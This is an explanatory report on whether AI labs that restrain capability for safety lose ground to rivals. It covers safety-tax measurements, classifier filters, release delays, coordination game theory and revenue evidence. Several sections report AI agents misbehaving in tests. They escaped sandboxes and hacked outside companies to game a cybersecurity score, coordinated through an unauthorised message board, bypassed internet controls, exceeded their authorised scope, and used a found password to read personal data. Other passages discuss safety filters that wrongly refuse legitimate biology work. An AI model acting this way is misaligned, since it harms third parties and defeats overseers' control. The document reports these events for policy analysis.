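# Whether AI labs that hold back capability for safety lose ground to rivals, and how such restraint could be made credible

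## What does a lab give up when it trades capability for safety?

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. They compete for customers, researchers, investors and computing chips, mostly by releasing stronger models than their rivals. Many of their leaders also think the strongest models could do serious harm, for example by helping attackers break into computer systems or by acting in ways their developers neither intended nor can stop.

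A lab that takes such dangers seriously can choose to build, release or use less capable AI than it could. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this capability restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that developers who lack that time at one stage of development enter the next stage unprepared, with stronger models.

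Pacing means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. For years, mostly academics and critics of the industry called for a slowdown, but that changed in 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that the industry might have to pace itself. What a lab would give up by doing so depends first on how it holds back.

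### Four ways of holding back

A lab can release a model on schedule but with safeguards that make it worse at some tasks. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking will also block some honest security engineers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the example of a speed limit that makes a self-driving car safer but slower. The usual name for such losses is the safety tax, which covers the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer system compared with an equally advanced but less safe one. Because the two systems must be equally advanced, the term doesn't apply to a model that is weak because its maker has fallen behind.

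Slowing training holds back a capability before it exists. In July 2026, for example, the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Altman. A model that hasn't been trained can't leak or misbehave, but the lab's own researchers can't use it either.

A lab can also finish a model and then delay or withhold its release. In April 2026, Anthropic described a model named Claude Mythos but did not release it. The model had found and exploited flaws that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades. A lab that withholds a model forgoes sales, but its staff can still use the model, perhaps to build the next one. OpenAI gave up more with a research prototype that took part in the July break-in. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the company deactivated and encrypted the prototype and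 restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI had never planned to sell the prototype, so the loss was to its research.

Finally, a lab can sell the model widely but limit its dangerous functions to a few vetted users. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers of this sort, although US officials forced the company to do so.

These methods affect the race differently. In comments published with a statement that lab employees signed in July 2026, OpenAI employee Brandon Houghton worries that rules covering only public models would "slow access without slowing the frontier". A rival that watches product launches might conclude that a lab had stopped developing stronger models when it had only stopped releasing them.

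Safety research takes money, staff and chips, but it doesn't limit what a model can do, and some of it makes the product better, since customers like a model that reliably does what they asked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that labs underinvest in safety work even if they care only about their own interests. He expects that more of it would raise sales, even if raw capability grew a little more slowly. He gives no figures, and it would be odd for companies that compete this hard to pass up such easy profit. Askell and colleagues assume that the same resources could have sped up development. Their argument requires only that safety work adds less speed than whatever else the lab would have spent those resources on.

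### What counts as losing ground

A lab that trades capability for safety might lose at least five kinds of competitive advantage. One is its lead over another lab, measured in months of progress or points on a capability index. The others are revenue, talent, investment (with the computing power it buys), and influence over government regulation. These affect one another, but a lab can lose one without immediately losing the rest. Withholding a finished model reduces revenue at once but may not affect the lead. Slower training shrinks the lead even while last year's products keep selling.

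The same conduct can hurt a lab on one measure and help it on another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take an interest in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Both remarks come from an essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei is not a neutral witness, and the quoted passages contain no numbers. Mowshowitz adds that a candidate who wants the job has a reason to praise the practice whether or not it mattered to them, and that outside pressure sometimes forced Anthropic to act as it did.

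Influence is even harder to measure. Axios credits the Mythos disclosure with pushing the Trump administration into a new role as the industry's gatekeeper. But within months, Nolan reports, export controls took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service for several weeks.

How much a delay hurts a lab also depends on whether being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues list the usual reasons it might be: the first company can keep its methods secret or patent them, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. But a latecomer can copy the leader's research without paying for it, and enters a market whose customers and regulations are better known. They concede that, on some accounts, latecomers' advantages often outweigh the leader's, and they present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic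 case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also doubt that AI development has an endpoint. If it doesn't, a lab that falls to second place this year has some chance of recovering next year.

Buyers could in principle make up part of the loss by paying more for safer AI. Customers do this in most industries, and a company that sells dangerous goods loses its reputation or ends up in court. But this works when buyers can tell which product is safe, which buyers of AI mostly can't, and much of the harm from a bad failure would fall on people who never bought the product. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market quickly. According to the paper, the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

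### Why pressure is greatest between equals

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, defines "competitive pressure" as how much a lab's chance of winning rises with each further unit it invests in winning, if its rival's investment stays fixed. If p(x, y) is the lab's chance of winning when it invests x and its rival invests y, the pressure is the slope ∂p/∂x.

Extra effort barely changes a lab's chance of leading when the lab is far ahead or far behind, and it changes nothing in a lottery with a fixed set of tickets. It matters a great deal when two labs are level and effort reliably improves performance. Moving a few engineers from safety testing to training might then decide which lab leads. Some competitors will drop out of a contest like that. Those that stay put more into winning, taking people and chips from other work. Safety work that helps a model perform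 will survive, but precautions that customers don't notice and that don't help the lab compete will suffer.

Carlsmith describes two ways for a single lab to hold back, neither of which helps much in a close race. One is what he calls "burning a lead", in which a lab that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. A lab that is level with its rivals has no lead to burn, so it can hold back only by "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down knowing that others will pass it. It might still do so to set an example, or because it refuses to be the one that causes a disaster. But the labs that stay in the race would go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

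### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. They write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need the option to gain time. Companies and countries would all be safer if they all slowed down, but each is, in the employees' words, "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

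Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each lab does better by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the lab that cuts safety overtakes it, and if the rival races, the lab at least keeps up. So both labs race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

Carlsmith thinks that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which would make mutual restraint much more likely. In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each goes for the stag only if he is sure of his partner. Similarly, a lab whose rival is racing can talk itself into racing too, on the grounds that its own AI would be safer and that it would rather win than lose. If the rival holds back, a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would still do better to race. But if racing could end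 in a catastrophe that kills the winner along with everyone else, the lab does better to hold back as well.

The game the labs are in depends largely on who gets hurt. Carlsmith has human extinction in mind, and his worked example concerns two countries. The prisoner's dilemma fits better when the harm is a hacked third party or a wave of fraud, because most of the damage falls on outsiders while the lab keeps the revenue. Carlsmith also admits that some players fit neither game. A company that doesn't believe in the danger will race whatever the others do, and wouldn't want a joint slowdown.

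The distinction matters because expectations can decide the outcome of a stag hunt. If labs expect one another to cheat, they race, and the expectation comes true. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that interact repeatedly can also reward restraint and punish its absence, which makes even a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt.

Anthropic has publicly taken the stag hunter's position. In a June 2026 essay quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the company wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A willing partner would say this, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma, because it could make the statement without slowing down and might persuade a rival to slow down first.

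This is why there is interest in credible commitments, which are promises that others believe because breaking them would be either impossible or both visible and harmful to the lab. Anthropic's offer isn't one so far, since it depends on verification methods that do not yet exist. In 2018 OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as able as people in all areas) before OpenAI did. But OpenAI would presumably judge whether a rival's values qualified, so outsiders could hardly tell whether it had kept the promise.

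Credible promises help more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, believable promises on both sides nearly solve the problem, because each lab then wants to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, if one lab makes a believable promise, the other can race without worrying about falling behind, so something has to bind both. The experts Nolan cites think the labs want roughly this kind of binding arrangement, one that is neutral and government-backed and can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

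### What the signatories want

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which first-day signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

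The statement is weak evidence of what a lab loses by holding back. It includes no estimate, and people who say that their company cannot slow down alone are also giving a reason for it not to slow down. Altman also says that OpenAI helped shape the wording, so the statement was not wholly independent of management. It is better evidence of what people inside the labs believe, since most of the signers gave their names.

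The signatories mean different things by "pacing" and disagree about whether it would help. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but he signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, writes in the published comments that he is afraid of every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, says in a thread that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knows have in mind something temporary, with progress "still much faster than even today's".

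They are just as divided over who should bind the labs. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, takes the stag-hunt view that coordination becomes possible once people in every lab, in both China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants any slowdown to be international and enforceable, and doesn't want the United States to slow while its competitors advance. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, warns that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now, because she considers the risks too serious to leave to the industry's voluntary commitments.

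## How much performance and time do safety measures cost?

The employees' statement gave no figure for what a lab loses by holding back, but researchers have measured some of the smaller losses: the reasoning ability a model loses in safety training, the computing power a safety filter uses, and the harmless requests it blocks. Lost time is harder to measure and is often the larger loss.

### Safety training and reasoning

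Before releasing a model, a lab trains it further to refuse harmful requests, often by showing it examples of refusals. This training may make the model worse at other tasks. The first findings came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues made the first comprehensive study and found that such training made models somewhat worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which blends the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of different versions of a model.

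Later work has studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three open reasoning models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen 32B, for five rounds each on 1,000 harmful questions with example answers. They used two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they compiled themselves, the model thinks briefly in fixed wording and then refuses. In SafeChain, which another group created, the model reasons at length before it answers.

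The model studied most closely, s1.1-32B, averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science (AIME24, GPQA and MATH500). Safety training with SafeChain lowered that average to 56.3%, and training with DirectRefusal lowered it to 32.5%. The share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 30.8% with SafeChain and to 0.8% with DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and erased the model's average gain on the three tests from learning to reason, leaving it below the 40.8% scored by the plain Qwen model it was built on.

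The other two models, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, also lost accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after DirectRefusal | Harmful answers after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
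| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 | 34.9 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

LIMO32B is an exception. Training it with SafeChain lowered its accuracy by eight points and made it give harmful answers slightly more often. This suggests that some of the accuracy loss comes from the training method rather than from making the model safer.

The experiment can't show how much of a drop in score comes from learning to refuse, because it compares each model only with itself before the training. The drop could also come from making five passes over a small, repetitive dataset. DirectRefusal also teaches a model to reason very briefly, which is a disadvantage in mathematics. Separating these causes would require training another copy of the model for equally long on harmless questions, with equally short reasoning. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified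 version of what a company does.

Other evidence also suggests that the training method itself can reduce ability. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) finds that ordinary fine-tuning on knowledge and reasoning, with no safety aim, damaged models' abilities outside the subject taught. One model's refusal rate on safe prompts also rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. Removing the part of the weight changes that resembled random noise restored some of the lost ability and left safety largely intact.

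*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss of reasoning ability to the examples used in safety training. These usually come from human writers or another model, so they don't resemble what the model being trained would write. Rewriting them to match its own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset, R1-ACT, compared with training on the originals, and the models were just as safe. The more the examples differed from a model's own output, the more reasoning ability it lost. This would explain why DeepSeek32B lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, whose examples were generated by a related DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek32B also became only a little safer, so perhaps the training changed it less.

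These papers measure the safety tax against different baselines, so they can report different taxes for the same finished model, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the tax, defines it as the drop in performance from the same reasoning model just before safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the drop from the raw pre-trained model, before any later training.

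The 2025 survey's definition assumes that safety training "will inevitably" sacrifice general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, argues that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss. That seems the better reading. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes adding synthetic text to the data a model learns from in its first stage of training, to make good behaviour more likely, and reports only a marginal effect on general capability. It also notes that developers are more likely to adopt a method that costs little and fits into their existing training.

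A few results suggest that safety training can improve performance. SafeChain reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite when they used it. DeepSeek said the final stage of R1's training was meant to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together, so nobody can tell what the safety part contributed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives a more persuasive example. One coding test, FrontierCode, fails any solution that touches files outside the task. At high effort, Fable 5.1 sometimes made small, unrequested changes, and it scored below its predecessor, Fable 5. Instructing it to be brief reduced the problem. Safety researchers want models to stay within the limits of a request, and customers pay for this, though here the improvement came from an instruction rather than safety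 training.

### Filters and wrongful refusals

Labs also put filters around their models. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, reads what users ask and what the main model answers, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. This takes computing power, and some of what it blocks is harmless.

Safety filters used to require substantial extra computing power. The first version of Anthropic's filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised refusals by 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant.

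In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) first made the filter harder to fool by having it read each answer together with the question. This took about 50% more compute than the old filter. They then added a lighter check that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the classifier that needs more compute. In the final version, the lighter check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity, which has to be computed anyway. This version uses one-fortieth as much compute as the improved filter from the first step.

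Anthropic puts the remaining compute overhead at about 1%. That fits the other figures, since 23.7% increased by half is about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%. The new filter flags 0.05% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but the older figure was an increase in refusals in a fairly small sample, so the improvement may not be sevenfold.

Those filters mainly blocked help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Refusals became a larger problem when Anthropic blocked more kinds of requests. In June 2026 it released one model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with looser safeguards, for a small group of vetted users. When the filter flagged a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions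 on average, and that it set the filter conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly".

Outside testers saw the filter switch to the older model more often than ordinary users did, because their questions are harder and more scientific. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch on about 8% of its tasks, and Fable 5 still came first. Another company, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 both with the older model filling in and with every refusal counted as a failure. On a hard subset of GPQA, it got 93.2% and second place under the first method, but 55.6% and 94th place under the second. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.1% to 74.9%. Most customers would hardly notice the filter, but it made the product much weaker for biologists.

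The cleanest measurement at a frontier lab comes from the September system card. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so comparing them nearly isolates the safeguards' effect on performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, each with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The 5.1-point gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 45% and 42%.

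Even with that loss, Fable 5.1 still scored higher on the test than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 52.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 37.3% on the public leaderboard. The loss was close to total on hacking tasks, where the filter caught every test and Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 4.8, which came out three months earlier. Neither comparison includes the performance lost to safety training, since both forms of the model went through it.

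Wrongful refusals tend to fall after a model launches. At launch, Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology questions. Two months later, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, but Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Some wrongful refusals also return with each stronger model. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than it had for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

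Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many wrongful refusals because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model "by weeks or months". As a result, other users got the model sooner, while biologists had legitimate requests refused.

### What a two-month delay costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, in a fairly straight line. If a lab stops for two months while the frontier moves at that speed, it forgoes

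14 × 2/12 ≈ 2.3 points.

GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 161.7 in Epoch's table. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June with 162.5, a gain of 0.8 points. Two months of progress is nearly three times that, but Fable 5's gain was smaller than usual. The median gain across the twelve new records set after September 2024, up to and including Fable 5, was 2.2 points, so a two-month hold gives up about as much as a typical new record adds.

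Terminal-Bench gives a rough way to compare delay with safeguards. Anthropic's public model went from 42.0% to 55.8% in the twelve weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. At that rate, the 5.1 points that separate Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1 equal about a month of progress, so a two-month hold would set the public model back roughly twice as much as the safeguards do. A hold would also affect every customer, not just those with questions about biology or hacking. This estimate uses one benchmark and one pair of releases, and if progress were slower, the safeguards would be equivalent to a longer delay.

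Two months is also longer than the typical model stays in first place. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an Epoch analysis in which the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, most recently in June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

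A two-month delay could therefore keep a model from ever ranking first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November 2025 and lost it to GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later, so Gemini would never have led if Google had waited until January. But Fable 5 could have come out in August instead of June and still taken first place, because no rival passed it in between. How much ground a lab loses by waiting depends heavily on when rivals release their next models, which the lab usually doesn't know when it has to decide.

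The seven-week figure also applies to models rather than companies. By a count from Epoch's table, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI held first place from December 2025 to June 2026 with four models in a row, so a company can stay in first place much longer than any one of its models.

Epoch AI's index is not precise enough to rank models with similar scores. The 90% intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 both run from about 159 to 165, so it isn't certain that Fable 5 was the stronger model. Epoch also refits the whole index when new results come in, which slightly changes old scores, and it warns that developers can tune their models for particular benchmarks.

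The loss may also be smaller than 2.3 points. That figure is based on work stopping, as it did in OpenAI's training pause of July 2026, but a lab that only delays a release can keep working on its next model.

Rank on the index doesn't determine revenue either, because customers also care about price, which the index leaves out. On coding tasks, Fable 5.1 matches or beats Fable 5 at roughly half the cost per task, and for a company with a large bill that could matter more than a point or two of capability. Two months would also not be enough to give Chinese labs the lead, since they have trailed American labs by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

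The pace may not stay at 14 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated it at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. A two-month hold would have set a lab back by 1.3 points in the earlier period and 2.5 in the later one.

If AI speeds up AI research, pausing would leave a lab even further behind in performance, because each stronger model would help its maker build the next one sooner. With steady progress, a lab that stops for two months stays 2.3 points behind. If progress gets faster as models get stronger, the lab may still be only two months behind, but the gap in points would keep growing. At 28 points a year, it would be 4.7 points. A lab that wants to be first to some dangerous or lucrative capability would care about the two-month delay, while customers comparing products would notice the 4.7-point gap.

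Outsiders cannot easily judge how far this has begun. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 remains well below its human researchers and that the model's effect on the speed of the company's own research is "in line with current trends". If Anthropic is right, there has been no sudden jump, but the trend itself could be accelerating.

Compounding would matter less to a lab that withheld a model only from customers, since its own researchers would keep most of the speed-up.

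## Have labs that held back lost ground to rivals?

Several labs have now held back models or training. Google probably lost the most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT while Google was still keeping its own chatbots private. The labs that held back in 2026 lost time and perhaps a period in first place, but Anthropic's sales kept growing and, according to press reports, so did OpenAI's. It is much harder to say how fast sales would have grown if the labs had not held back.

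### Google and Anthropic before ChatGPT

Google announced a conversational model named LaMDA in May 2021 but did not offer it as a public product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told staff that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. By then ChatGPT had tens of millions of users, and people commonly used its name for AI chatbots in general.

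Google recovered in capability, and Gemini 3 Pro briefly ranked first on Epoch AI's index in November 2025. But the recovery took three years and required money and chips that few companies have. Google's caution was only partly about safety, because a chatbot that invented facts could also embarrass a company that sells search. The case shows that being late to a new market can set a company back, whatever the reason for the delay.

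Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT's release too. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

OpenAI took the consumer market in the meantime. Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs* (2025) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a year) at $10 billion in June 2025 and Anthropic's at "substantially beyond" $4 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at almost five times as much as Anthropic. Anthropic made 80% of its sales to businesses, a market where it was already competing strongly with OpenAI. An early Claude might have matched ChatGPT's success, but Anthropic was a year-old company with no consumer product, and OpenAI itself didn't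 expect ChatGPT to be such a hit.

### Four months without Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos models for longer than any others. Dario Amodei says the company first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. He wrote this on X in October, in reply to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

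The public rankings are consistent with that. OpenAI held first place on Epoch AI's index throughout the hold, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version, in June and took the lead. Anthropic might have led for several more months if it had started selling a Mythos model in February. But the February model may have been weaker than the one released in June, so we can only guess how much ground Anthropic lost.

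Revenue is easier to follow because Anthropic published a share prospectus on 26 October. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), based on an earlier look at the filing, gives $11.5 billion for a single quarter. That must be the second quarter, which leaves about $4.8 billion for the first. Revenue therefore grew 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second, even though the public couldn't buy Anthropic's best model for most of the second quarter.

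Growth slowed after the model went on sale. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing Bloomberg, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up about 45% from the second quarter. The prospectus has no full accounts for that quarter, but its other numbers support the figure. Revenue for the twelve months to the end of September was about $35 billion. Subtracting revenue for the first half of 2026 and a plausible figure for late 2025 leaves between $15 billion and $17 billion for the third quarter.

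Mowshowitz blames the slower quarter mainly on the products. Customers disliked several of the Opus models, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage dips in summer. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably hurt sales too. The Mythos hold could also have had a delayed effect, since customers who chose another supplier in spring may have stayed with it.

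### OpenAI's pauses and the two Astra models

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

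OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with the most advanced hacking functions switched off for ordinary users. Astra scored 167 on Epoch AI's index, against 162.5 for Fable 5, so OpenAI was back in first place within a week of ending the delay.

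The pause may have set OpenAI back more than that ranking suggests. A training run that starts late mostly delays the next model, and Astra was probably well advanced by July. OpenAI also had little choice, because a company whose agents have just broken into another business could lose customers or face a government order if it carried on as before.

The second hold looks more damaging to OpenAI. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past controls on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models, and by 28 September it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

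Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A month later, Mowshowitz considered it clearly the best model available and expected it to remain so at least until OpenAI released its 6.2 models. GPT-6.1 Astra might have challenged Opus 5.5 in October if OpenAI had not shelved it. This is the closest case in the 2026 record to a rival profiting directly from a lab's restraint. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how good Astra was, and it might have sold badly anyway because it exceeded its permissions.

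OpenAI also put off raising money on the stock market. Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic listed its shares in November, but they dipped below their first-day price the following week (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*), so going first did not clearly give it an advantage.

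### What Anthropic postponed and what it told investors

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had also delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened protections against the theft of model weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Better security makes it harder for criminals or hostile states to steal a dangerous model. It also protects the company's most valuable property, so a lab with no interest in public safety might have done the same. Any ground Anthropic lost through the delay will appear when the new model is due, so the rankings of late 2026 can't show it.

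Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, and suspended some cybersecurity tests. Four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests that were meant to have no internet access, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. While working on an impossible task, one model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system and read an individual's personal data. The company blames a configuration error and says it found no sign that the models were trying to evade oversight.

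In its IPO prospectus, which must disclose risks to investors, Anthropic lists its own safety decisions as a risk to the business. It says pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It also warns that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages. A warning that restraint could cost sales is therefore weak evidence that it has. Factual disclosures are stronger evidence because a company can face legal penalties for false ones, and one of them allows a rough estimate of what a safety measure costs. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were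 breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers will have broken commercial terms that have nothing to do with safety. Still, a lab that caught them all immediately would have given up more revenue than Anthropic made in the first half of 2025.

Other labs' mistakes can also hurt Anthropic. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's statement that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If that is right, a careful lab can pay for precautions and still lose business because of a rival's accident.

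### What customers punish

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that buyers already punish unsafe products, so labs have a commercial reason to hold a model until it is ready. In September he pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had less to lose by waiting than Anthropic or OpenAI, because those two held the top places on Artificial Analysis's index that month.

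Customers can move quickly. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and The Indian Express notes that many can cut their spending by using Claude less. Most spent more instead. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 the year before. A group of customers that had spent $100 a year earlier was now spending about $900.

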